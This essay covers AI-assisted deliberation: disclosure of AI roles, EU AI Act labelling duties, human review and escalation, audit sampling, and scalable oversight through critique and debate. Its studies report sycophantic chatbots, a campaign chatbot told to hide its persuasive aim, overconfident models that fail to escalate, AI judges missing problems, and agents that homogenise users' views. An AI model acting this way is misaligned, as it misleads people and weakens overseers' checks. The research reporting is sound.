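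The operators of the AI writers have also changed. Indicator, a news site, warned that power over Community Notes was passing from the public to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By June 2026 the largest writer was the company that owns the platform. Li and colleagues had presented the programme as an alternative to top-down fact-checking. That contrast is weaker when a company writes half the visible notes on its own platform, even if volunteers can reject any of them.

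SpaceXAI's AI note writer, Community Writer, has to meet the same entry tests and quotas as other AI note writers. The company has published the code and the instructions it gives the models, and outsiders can download the notes and ratings. These measures help, but Community Writer runs on Grok, whose political answers the company has changed before, and volunteers who judge notes one at a time cannot tell whether the selection of posts is slanted. To check for this, someone independent of SpaceXAI would have to compare the posts its filters discard with those they let through.

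## What people should be told about the system's role

Anyone can read the code and instructions that SpaceXAI publishes for its note writer, but few readers of its notes will. Most depend on whatever short notice comes with the text, as do people who read a group statement or an arbitration award. Disclosure means telling people that an AI system is involved and what part it plays. How much of this a notice includes affects what the reader can do next.

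### Five things to disclose

A town council that uses AI to draft a group statement on the voting age could disclose five separate things about it.

| What the council discloses | Example | What a resident can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That AI is involved | An AI system played a part | Decide whether to take part, or read more warily |
| What the system did | It wrote the whole text | Judge how much of the wording came from people |
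| Whose aims and instructions it follows | The council told it to find wording most of the group would accept | Look for anything that aim might leave out |
| What sources it used | Only the residents' own writing | See that nobody looked up the facts |
| How much a person checked | A facilitator compared the draft with all five opinions | Decide whether to check it again, and whom to ask |

Organisations often tell people that they are using AI without saying how closely humans review its work or what instructions it follows. Parties who choose the AI Arbitrator know that AI will draft the award, but not how long the human arbitrator will spend on their documents. Grok's users knew they were talking to an AI system, but they could not see the instructions behind its political answers until xAI published the prompts.

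### A weak and a strong notice

Suppose the council puts this notice above the statement:

> We used AI to help prepare this statement.

The notice is true but of little use to Person 5, who worries that parents will influence 16-year-old voters. Person 5 could distrust the statement or leave the process, but can't tell from the notice whether the system corrected the spelling or chose which reasons to include. Nor does the notice list anyone to ask.

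A stronger notice might read:

> An AI system wrote this statement from five residents' opinions and their criticisms of its first draft. The council told it to find wording that most of the group would accept. The system did not look up any facts. Dana Reed, the council's facilitator, compared the statement with all five opinions and made no changes. If you think the statement misrepresents you, you can write to the complaints officer by 14 May, and the officer will review it.

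Person 5 now knows that the system was searching for wording that would satisfy most of the group, and so has good reason to check whether the statement still includes the minority's objection. If it doesn't, Person 5 also knows that a named person read and approved the draft, and knows how to complain. A journalist who wants to quote the statement can see that nobody has checked its facts.

Even so, Person 5 can't see the other four opinions, so can't judge whether the statement is fair to the people who wrote them. Person 5 also can't tell whether Reed made a careful comparison or skimmed the draft. People could trust a detailed notice more than a vague one, so a detailed notice would do more harm if it were false. The council should therefore keep a record of the review that an auditor could compare with the notice.

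Residents need some of this information before they agree to take part, particularly that the system is involved and what its aim is. The council can describe the review only once it has happened. It would make sense to give the information in two parts, one with the invitation and the other with the draft.

### Who stays away when AI runs the discussion

Telling people in advance about the system's role may put some of them off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, measured this with a survey experiment on 1,850 people, chosen to be representative of adults in Germany. Each person read short descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, from a set of 12 that included summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three of the six were randomly attributed to AI tools and three to people. Participants then said how interested they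 would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

In 47.4 per cent of responses, people were willing to take part when a person did the task, compared with 40.0 per cent when AI did it. The share expecting a good-quality discussion fell from 56.9 to 47.5 per cent. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this drop the "AI penalty". If people acted as they answered, a council that could attract 474 residents to a discussion run by people would attract 400 to one run by AI, about 16 per cent fewer.

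The penalty was smaller among people who thought AI would benefit society and among those more inclined to believe AI could have human qualities, such as a sense of humour. It was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI. People who used AI more were less reluctant to take part, but their expectations of quality fell by about as much as everyone else's. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

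This could be a problem for a council that wants a representative group. Councils often recruit by age, sex and education, and a group could match the population on all three but contain too few people who distrust AI. The council would notice only if it asked residents about their attitudes to AI. It could also offer a discussion run by a person, so residents who object to AI can still be heard.

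People were especially hesitant about AI that summarised or organised arguments, as the Habermas Machine does. They rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones. Among 761 people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run task, 45 per cent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with people.

People who have used AI facilitators are more positive. Tessler and colleagues cite a study in which participants on Stanford's platform rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one on several measures, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

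These ratings come only from people who had already agreed to take part, so they leave out anyone whom AI would have kept away and don't show that the German respondents were mistaken. The German respondents were given only a sentence or two, which told them that AI was involved and what it would do, but not what it was meant to achieve or who would check its work. A fuller notice might have reassured some of them and worried others. The best test would be to send real invitations with different notices and count who turns up.

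### What a label does to trust and persuasion

A label might also affect how people respond to what they read. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

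The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Support rose by almost exactly as much among people who saw the AI label as among people who saw no label. It rose by about one point more among people who thought a human expert had written the message, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Disbelief in the AI label doesn't explain these results, since 94.6 per cent of those who saw it accepted it.

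Earlier studies had more mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, describes one study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI. In another, people rated an adviser as less competent after learning it was an AI system, but they thought no worse of the advice and were just as willing to use it. What people say about a source can evidently differ from how much it influences them. Gallegos and colleagues measured that influence directly, so their result is the better guide to persuasion.

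Three papers from 2026 report tests of notices that told people more than a plain AI label does. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

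Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, used a more general warning with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that people can instruct AI systems to persuade and that these systems may present information selectively. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which some of the 2,610 participants read that their AI system was sycophantic.

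| Notice | Study | Effect on persuasion or influence | Effect on trust or liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label on a message | Gallegos and colleagues | None detected | Not measured directly |
| AI label on a chatbot | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | None detected (13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without a label) | None detected |
| AI label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Cut by about half, to 6.3 points | Chatbot rated 5 points colder out of 100 |
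| Warning that AI may be trying to persuade | Orchinik and Rand | Cut by about half | No significant change in trust in AI generally |
| Warning that the system is sycophantic | *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | Little change | Slightly lower trust in the system |

A plain AI label therefore seems to have little effect on trust or persuasion, at least in a conversation with a chatbot. This is probably because people already know what they are talking to. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98 per cent of every group, including the group that saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30 per cent of the group without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

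Explaining the system's aim can reduce its influence, but it is less clear why. In one of Orchinik and Rand's two experiments, also telling people which side the AI would take worked no better than the general warning alone. The notices may simply have made people more wary. If so, the same warning might also make people resist an accurate, even-handed mediator, which neither study tested. Orchinik and Rand's paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the effect in that experiment was of borderline statistical significance.

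Notices seem less effective against flattery. People who read the sycophancy warnings thought the system was less objective and were less willing to use it again, but it influenced them almost as much. Someone whose chatbot has just told them they were right in a quarrel may accept that chatbots flatter people in general and still believe that this one was right about them.

### Disclosure and autonomy

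The main argument for requiring a plain label, even if it has so little effect, is that disclosure protects autonomy, a person's ability to form their own opinions and make their own choices. People need to know where a statement came from to decide how much weight to give it, and they usually can't work that out from the text. The organisation that produced the statement knows and can easily tell them. If it doesn't tell them, it takes part of that decision away from them.

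This argument holds even if the notice doesn't change anyone's mind. A patient who learns the risks of an operation and goes ahead anyway still had a right to know them. The same reasoning applies to the AI penalty. If some residents don't want software summarising their political views, a notice that leads them to stay away has helped them do what they wanted, even though the council would have preferred them to take part.

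However, the argument supports disclosing a chatbot's instructions much better than it supports disclosing only that it is a chatbot. People deciding how far to trust a campaign's chatbot need to know what the campaign told it to do, and it is usually obvious that they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to philosophical work arguing that covert influence is wrong because its purpose is hidden. Their results fit this view, since much of the chatbot's influence disappeared once people could read its instructions.

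### Ignored notices, lost trust and shifted responsibility

One objection to disclosure is that people ignore notices. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's labelled group remembered the label, but they were paid to take part, and the label stayed on screen throughout a single short conversation. People who see the same banner on every website soon stop reading it. This is a reason to keep notices short and put them where people make a decision. The council could put two sentences, with a link to the rest, above the button that residents click to endorse a statement. It should also avoid labelling trivial uses of AI, such as correcting spelling, because residents would learn to skip the notices that matter.

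A more serious worry is that notices lower trust in good work. The AI penalty suggests they do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read the chatbot's instructions also thought worse of the campaign behind it. Some of that loss of trust was deserved, because the campaign had told its chatbot to hide its aim. But a council with a fair and accurate system could lose participants through no fault of its own.

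Labelling only some texts can make this worse. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people read identical Airbnb profiles. Profiles described as AI-written lost trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human profiles. The paper also reports that when some items carry a credibility warning, people find the others more believable. If this applies to AI labels too, a council officer's badly written statement could seem better than it is beside a good one with an AI label.

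Hiding the AI system would be a poor way to protect its reputation, because residents who found out later would have reason to distrust the council as well as the software. It would be better to disclose its use and add evidence about the quality of its drafts. The council could report how often its facilitators find omissions in them, and how that compares with statements written by people. Tessler and colleagues also recommend explaining to participants how the system works. These steps might not remove the penalty, but they would give sceptical residents more than a general impression of AI to judge by.

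Notices can also shift responsibility onto the reader. Suppose the council writes "AI can make mistakes, so please check this statement" and then cancels the facilitator's review. Each resident now has to find errors, but none of them can see all five opinions. In the experiment on sycophancy, warnings left people almost as easily influenced as before, so it would be unfair for a developer to rely on them and then claim that users knew about the problem.

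A notice should never replace work that the organisation could do itself. One test is whether readers could realistically act on what they are told. A council can reasonably ask residents to check whether a statement represents their own opinion, but it has to check for itself whether the system treats minorities fairly across 200 groups, because residents can't.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

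Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires some disclosure. Two of its transparency duties matter most for AI mediation.

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The rule does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, or to some law enforcement systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as informing people. A sentence buried in the terms and conditions is not enough by itself, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as legal advice and complaints handling.

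Article 50(4) requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or manipulate published text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The table shows how these duties would probably apply to a council and to social media notes in the EU.

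| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A resident types an opinion into the system and receives a draft | The provider must ensure the resident knows it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| A facilitator uses AI to write a draft, reviews it properly and sends it herself | No notice under Article 50(1) |
| Only the five residents see the statement | No label under Article 50(4), because the council has not published it |
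| The council publishes the statement online without a review | The council must label it |
| The council publishes it after a proper review and takes editorial responsibility | No label |
| An AI writer's note appears under a post about an election | Whoever runs the AI writer must probably label it, unless they do so as a purely personal activity |

In the last case, volunteers' ratings would probably not count as human review. The Commission expects reviewers to have relevant knowledge and check the facts, but a volunteer can rate a note without opening its sources. It is also hard to say who holds editorial responsibility for a note that hundreds of strangers have rated.

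Of the five things a council could disclose, Article 50 mostly requires only the first, that AI is involved. Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as negotiating a contract, should also disclose whom they are acting for. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the rules focus too much on what a system is and too little on what it is meant to do. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name their sponsors and, when they use personal data to target people, to explain how. They would also make statements of purpose binding and open to audit, since a campaign could lie about its chatbot's instructions.

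#### Dates and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the delay to the Act's high-risk rules did not change that date. Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI output so that software can detect it, has a later deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *The European Commission issues draft guidelines on the transparency requirements*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The extra time appears to be for systems already on the market in August. It does not postpone the duties to tell people that they are talking to AI and to label public-interest text.

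The Commission approved the content of its guidelines on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

On 10 June, the Commission published a separate, voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, that gives practical steps for marking and labelling AI content. According to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*, both the Commission and the European AI Board accept that organisations can demonstrate compliance by following the code. An organisation can also use it to show that its human review qualifies for the exemption. This may be most useful to bodies such as councils, which don't have a newspaper's established editorial standards.

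### When a reviewed text needs no label

The exemption for reviewed text has a sensible basis. Newspapers have long printed copy from news agencies, and readers rely on the editor to check it. If a competent person has checked an AI-written text and takes responsibility for it, readers have less need to know how it was written. The exemption also gives publishers a reason to pay for a proper review.

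The labelling exemption for reviewed text is much harder to defend if the review is perfunctory, because readers then lose both the label and the protection that was meant to replace it. The Commission's guidelines try to prevent this by requiring the reviewer to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the grammar or giving "cursory editorial approval" does not count, and any substantial change by an AI system after the review ends the exemption. If Cole, the arbitrator who skimmed a draft award for two minutes, reviewed a news site's AI-written articles in the same way, the articles would need labels.

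A reader can't see how carefully someone reviewed an article. An unlabeled text might come from a human writer, from an AI system whose work an editor checked thoroughly, or from an AI system whose work an editor barely read. Reviewers also have an incentive to rush. If a proper review takes ten minutes and a skim takes one, a council with 200 statements could save 30 hours by skimming them, and nobody outside the council would notice.

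Even a careful fact-check of a group statement can miss an omission, such as the worry about parental influence, so reviewers also need to compare the statement with the residents' opinions.

The exemption would be sounder if publishers had to keep a short record of who reviewed each text, what they compared it with and what they changed. Regulators could then inspect a sample of these records. The guidelines already call for publishers to disclose who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them, which gives readers somewhere to complain. But a resident who doesn't know that AI drafted the statement is unlikely to ask how it chose which reasons to include. The council could solve this by publishing the strong notice anyway, since the exemption only removes the duty to label a reviewed text.

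## Which tasks to automate and which to leave to people

The council must decide whether a person should check a statement before it can write a notice telling residents who checked it. Few jobs in mediation are entirely human or entirely automated. A person or software can propose an output, check it, decide whether it takes effect, or reverse it afterwards. On Community Notes, for example, software may propose a note, but people's ratings determine whether it is shown.

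### Criteria for dividing the work

The best division of tasks between people and AI depends on the stakes, whether anyone can undo a mistake, whether the output concerns checkable facts or contested values, the volume of work, and the system's measured error rate.

High stakes and permanent effects favour a human decision. High volume favours automation, since a small staff cannot read thousands of notes a week carefully. A low error rate justifies lighter checks, provided someone has measured it on the same kind of task.

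Decisions about contested values have no error rate. An auditor can count the wrong dates in a thousand notes, but can't count how often a system picked the wrong voting rule, because reasonable people disagree about which rule is right. Improving the software therefore doesn't make these decisions suitable for automation.

Kandikatla and Radeljić match the human role to the level of risk, which is a sensible start, but risk only indicates how valuable a good check would be. Whether a person could carry out that check depends on how much there is to check and what the person can see.

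The table applies the criteria to four tasks. It is a recommendation and does not describe current practice.

| Task | What matters most | Proposes | Checks | Decides | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising residents' opinions | Omissions are easy to miss, but a person can find them in a small group | AI system | Facilitator, against every opinion | The group, by vote | Complaints officer |
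| Choosing a voting rule | Contested values, and only one decision to make | Council staff, with software showing how each rule would work | Residents, who can object | The council, before anyone writes an opinion | The council, for later discussions |
| Publishing a correction to a post | Checkable facts, high volume, and readers who may never see a retraction | AI system or volunteer | Software for links and quotations, people for meaning | People with differing views | Later raters or an editor, who should notify readers |
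| Issuing an arbitration award | High stakes and very limited appeal | AI system, after the arbitrator has noted her own view | Arbitrator, against the file, with comments from the parties | Arbitrator | A court, on narrow grounds |

The same task can belong in different rows of such a table, depending on how people use the result. A group statement needs little checking if five people use it to start a conversation, but much more if a council will quote it when voting on a budget.

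### Checking everything

A council that publishes 200 statements a year can have a person read them all in about 33 hours, at ten minutes each. At the same pace, the 8,109 notes that AI accounts wrote in February 2026 would take more than 1,350 hours to read, which is full-time work for more than eight people that month.

Even when there is time for a full check, it can fail because reviewers defer to the draft or spoil sound drafts more often than they fix faulty ones. Checking may also bring less benefit than expected when the system improves. In Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer then checks less, so in his example about 0.85 per cent of drafts go out wrong whether the system makes mistakes in 10 per cent of them or in 2 per cent. The better system saves time, but readers see no fewer errors until its error rate drops below 0.85 per cent.

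In this model, making errors easier to find reduces the number that get through. Software that marks the parts of residents' opinions left out of a draft could therefore help the council improve quality more than a slightly more accurate drafting system would.

The model also suggests that too much trust does more harm than too little. A reviewer who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is loses almost five times as much time as one who thinks it is ten times less reliable, when missed errors are counted as lost time. But Lijo assumes that reviewers never make a sound draft worse, so the real advantage of suspicion is probably smaller.

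### Escalating uncertain or serious cases

Under escalation, the system handles routine cases alone and passes the rest to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the point at which it should do so. If a person always gets the case right, the system should escalate whenever its chance of being correct is below

1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and a bad statement causes 40 minutes of complaints and corrections. The confidence threshold for skipping review is then 1 − 10/40, or 75 per cent. If a bad statement causes 1,000 minutes of that work, the threshold rises to 99 per cent and the system should escalate nearly everything.

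The rule works only if the system can estimate its own accuracy, and many can't. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and condition. They differed greatly in how readily they escalated, and neither their size nor their design predicted this. One acted alone when its estimated accuracy was 53 per cent, while others escalated most cases even when theirs was above 90 per cent.

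Training helped with only part of the problem. The researchers trained one model to weigh the burden of a review against the harm of an error. After training, it made almost perfect choices when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it generated an unfounded one, and its score fell to about 84 per cent. It could do the calculation but still could not identify when its predictions were wrong. Most of the models were small or are now fairly old, so newer ones may do better, but a council would have to test the model it planned to use.

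#### When the system is confidently wrong

Suppose a system drafts 1,000 group statements and 100 of them leave out an important objection. The system sends the 300 drafts with the lowest confidence to a facilitator, who corrects 80 per cent of the omissions in those drafts.

If those 300 drafts include 80 of the faulty ones, she corrects 64, and 36 faulty statements go out. If the system's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the 300 drafts include only about 30 faulty ones, so she corrects 24 and 76 go out. The system's accuracy and the facilitator's workload and skill are the same in both cases. The difference comes from the confident mistakes, which she never sees, so more training would not help her correct them.

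AI systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human help. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on questions about medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a company that sells AI services. Two of the systems were 72.8 and 72.5 per cent accurate on their own. To reach 76 per cent with human help, the first had to send 39.2 per cent of cases to a person and the second 29.6 per cent. An institution that compared the two on accuracy alone would have missed a large difference in staff costs. The referral figures depend on how well the human reviewers are assumed to perform, and 76 per cent is a low target for anything important.

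A second AI system can catch some confident mistakes, but not those it shares with the first. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports one test in which a stronger AI judge corrected 60 of a weaker one's 75 errors. Both judges made the other 15 errors, so no way of combining the two could have corrected them.

An automated checker can also miss problems that its instructions don't mention. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an AI judge with human review of conversations in which AI agents handled transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged none of the 23 problems that human review found. The paper links such failures to the judge's scoring rubric. The paper relied largely on the findings of a single analyst, who probably missed problems too.

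Escalating by subject avoids some of this. The council could send every statement about policing or asylum to a person, however confident the system is. But if the system decides which statements are about policing, it can get that wrong too, so the council should label each question's subject when it sets the question.

#### Choosing which part of a case to check

A system can ask for human judgement on particular parts of a case instead of passing the whole case to a person. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied this approach using 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. An AI model scored each paper on ten aspects, including originality, clarity and ethics. The researchers then asked which human judgements would add most to a prediction of the paper's average review score.

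AI scores alone were a poor guide. When asked directly, one model recommended accepting 2,166 of 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. But when the researchers added human judgements on three aspects (evidence for the claims, originality and significance), the typical prediction error was 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, slightly lower than the 0.481 from human judgements on all ten aspects without AI.

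The best rule for choosing which aspects people should score combined how much the human judgement mattered to the final score with how much of that judgement the AI scores failed to predict. Sending people the aspects on which they would probably disagree most with the AI worked clearly worse, because some large disagreements can be corrected without a person. If a model always scores clarity two points too high, software can subtract two points. But if it gives almost every paper the same score for evidence, those scores provide no information to correct, and only a person can supply the missing judgement.

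The rule never chose ethics, because at most 3.8 per cent of reviews discussed it. An aspect that rarely comes up has little effect on average accuracy, even if it is decisive when it does. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that a person always check such aspects, regardless of the statistics. Doing this for ethics added one human judgement per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. For group statements, the council could have a person always check whether a draft has dropped a minority's reason, and leave grammar and length to software.

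A language model extracted the human judgements in these results from existing reviews, which probably makes the predictions look better than they would be in use. Tan and colleagues also don't claim that their method saves time. A reviewer who comments on only three aspects still has to read the paper, just as a facilitator who looks only for missing objections still has to read every opinion.

### Auditing a random sample

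Random checks can find mistakes that the system made with high confidence, because the system has no influence over which outputs a person sees. They can also show how often the system is wrong, though this takes more checks than many people expect.

If 1 per cent of a system's statements are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen statements are all sound is 0.99^*n*. For 100 statements this chance is 37 per cent, so finding no errors in 100 checks is weak evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. For 299 statements it falls just below 5 per cent, so an auditor who finds no errors in about 300 random checks can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The number of error-free checks needed for this level of confidence is roughly three divided by the error rate the auditor wants to rule out.

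| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |

A good system can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5 per cent, it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 checks without a mistake. An auditor could plan in advance to allow one error, but would then need 473 checks to support the same claim.

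The calculation also holds only if the checker notices every error. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught 31 per cent of the hardest errors. If a facilitator caught softened objections at that rate, finding none in 299 checks would show only that the true rate of softened objections is below about 3.2 per cent. Planting known errors in the sample would show what share she catches.

The checks also need to be independent. Lijo found no natural errors in 140 AI-drafted financial briefs, which would put the error rate below 2.1 per cent. But he notes that the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, so they were less informative than 140 unrelated ones. Similarly, ten group statements on the same question could all share one mistake or all avoid it.

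A sample is evidence only about the system and the kind of work it came from. If the supplier installs a new model, or the council moves from parking to asylum, the council has to restart its count of checks because the old results may no longer apply. Chatrath and colleagues have a similar rule for escalation, under which anyone who changes the policy after seeing the test results has to test it again on fresh cases. A council that publishes 100 statements a month and gets a new model every two months could never complete 300 checks on one version, so it should keep checking every statement and require its supplier to announce changes.

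A low overall error rate can hide a higher one on a particular topic. If a tenth of a platform's notes concern elections, a random sample of 300 will include about 30 of them. If checkers find no errors in those 30, they can rule out only an error rate above about 9.5 per cent, so election notes would need their own sample. Audits also usually happen after publication, too late to help people a bad note has already misled.

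None of these patterns is enough by itself for a system with a large and varied workload. It makes most sense for people to check every output of the most serious kinds, for the system to escalate cases it has low confidence in, and for auditors to check a random sample of the rest. The sample has to include high-confidence outputs, because the other two checks would miss confident mistakes in less serious cases.

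### AI help for the people who check

Some work, such as a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions, is too large or difficult for a person to check alone. Scalable oversight means giving people AI help with such checks. Its main methods are critiques, debate and splitting the task into parts.

In a critique, one AI system looks for faults in another's work and a person judges whether they are real. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which AI critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, a task close to checking a group statement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in the same research, larger models were better critics but their own writing was harder to criticise, so better AI does not automatically make checking easier.

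In a debate, AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, on the theory that each will expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this with questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debates to 57.6 per cent afterwards, but they were still wrong more than two times in five. A smaller rise on related topics was far from statistically significant, and AI judges weaker than the debaters did not improve consistently.

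Debate may also help least with overseeing the strongest AI systems, where people need it most. A 2025 study cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared four ways of overseeing AI. Debate did best, but every method became less successful as the overseen system became stronger.

For a group statement, one system could argue that the draft is fair while another looks for a missing objection. The facilitator should not simply side with the more convincing system, because AI can be persuasive even when its claims are false. Each system should have to quote the residents' own words, and software should confirm the quotations, as it did for the assistant in the Los Angeles debt cases. The facilitator could then check whether Person 5's reason is missing by reading two short passages, though these would not settle whether the reason was important enough to include.

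The third method is to split a large task until each piece is small enough for a person to check. Researchers did this in 2021 to summarise books with a model that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which discusses using AI in safety research, points out that some pieces still require judgements on which experts disagree. Splitting is still useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

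### A thousand residents in a hundred groups

Tessler and colleagues' plan for 1,000 residents applies this kind of splitting to mediation. The system would work on three levels.

| Level | What the system reads | Statements it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 1,000 opinions, in groups of ten | 100 |
| Clusters | 100 table statements, in groups of ten | 10 |
| Everyone | 10 cluster statements | 1 |
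| Total | | 111 |

At the average length in the 2024 experiments, the table and cluster statements would add almost 14,000 words to the residents' 65,000, but people can share the reading. Ten facilitators could each check one cluster's ten table statements and the statement that combines them. At ten minutes per statement, this would take each facilitator under two hours, and one of them could then check the final statement. A resident could find out what had happened to their own opinion by reading only three statements.

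However, every level is another chance to lose something. If each step kept a particular minority reason 90 per cent of the time, the reason would survive all three steps only 73 per cent of the time. (The 90 per cent is invented.)

Repeated majority votes can also let a minority decide the outcome. If each step simply adopted the majority view, a proposal would need the support of six of the ten people at a table, six of the ten tables in a cluster and six of the ten clusters. That means 216 (6 × 6 × 6) of the 1,000 residents could carry it even if everyone else opposed it. This is an extreme case, because the Habermas Machine looks for wording that people will accept rather than just counting votes. Seating people at random would make such a result very unlikely, but seating them by neighbourhood could make it more likely.

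A running tally would deal with both problems. Each table's statement could come with a list of the reasons it left out and the number of people who gave each one, and the next level would add up these counts. An objection raised by one person at every table would then reach the final stage as an objection from 100 people. Someone would still have to decide when two differently worded reasons count as the same, and a facilitator could check a sample of those decisions.

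The plan is only a proposal. The 2024 experiments tested the system on groups of about five, and nobody has shown that it works as well when its inputs are statements by other groups. Tessler and colleagues also do not settle who would vote at the upper levels. All 1,000 residents could rank the final candidates, which would be a useful protection. Alternatively, each table could send a delegate, which would save time but give people less control.

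### AI representatives that deliberate for people

All of these arrangements still need residents to write an opinion and read a draft. *Habermolt* describes a public website of the same name that removes this requirement. An AI agent interviews a user and keeps notes on their views. At regular intervals, it joins discussions for which it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the available group statements and can propose one of its own. The user may not know about the discussion, but can later edit anything the agent has done. They also receive a weekly email highlighting the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

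The argument for AI representatives is that they preserve participation. A parent with two jobs may never have three evenings for a citizens' assembly, and without an AI representative would often have no voice at all. People already accept representation by politicians, who know far less about any one voter than an agent could learn in an interview. An agent can also attend hundreds of discussions and, unlike a politician, take instructions from one person.

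This argument depends on the agent expressing that person's views, and early evidence casts doubt on whether it does. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison included only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and users of such a website may think alike. Still, the pattern suggests that some of the views came from the underlying models.

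Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the website, only eight had ever revised one. Some of the others were probably satisfied, but the figures don't show how many never looked.

Even a perfectly accurate agent would face a deeper objection, because many supporters of deliberation value it for how it changes the people who take part. Participants hear reasons they had not considered, explain themselves to people who disagree and sometimes change their minds. If Person 5's agent receives a good answer to the worry about parental influence, Person 5 learns nothing from it. The agent could try to predict how the discussion would have changed Person 5's mind, but then the council would be counting an opinion that Person 5 has never held.

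Defenders could reply that elections also count opinions without improving them, and that most people miss most political discussions anyway. *Habermolt* adds that users may learn something from reading the final statement, though it has no way of measuring this. These are fair reasons to use AI representatives as a richer kind of opinion poll, or to find out which questions deserve a proper discussion, but they do not justify presenting the result as what residents concluded after deliberating.

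On the website, software proposes the opinions, ranks the statements and picks the winner. People can only reverse its decisions, and few do. That may be acceptable while nothing depends on the outcome. Before a council relied on such a system, it should require each resident to read and approve the opinion submitted in their name, and count those who don't reply as absent. Fewer people would appear to take part, but the council would know that those it counted had at least seen the opinion attributed to them.
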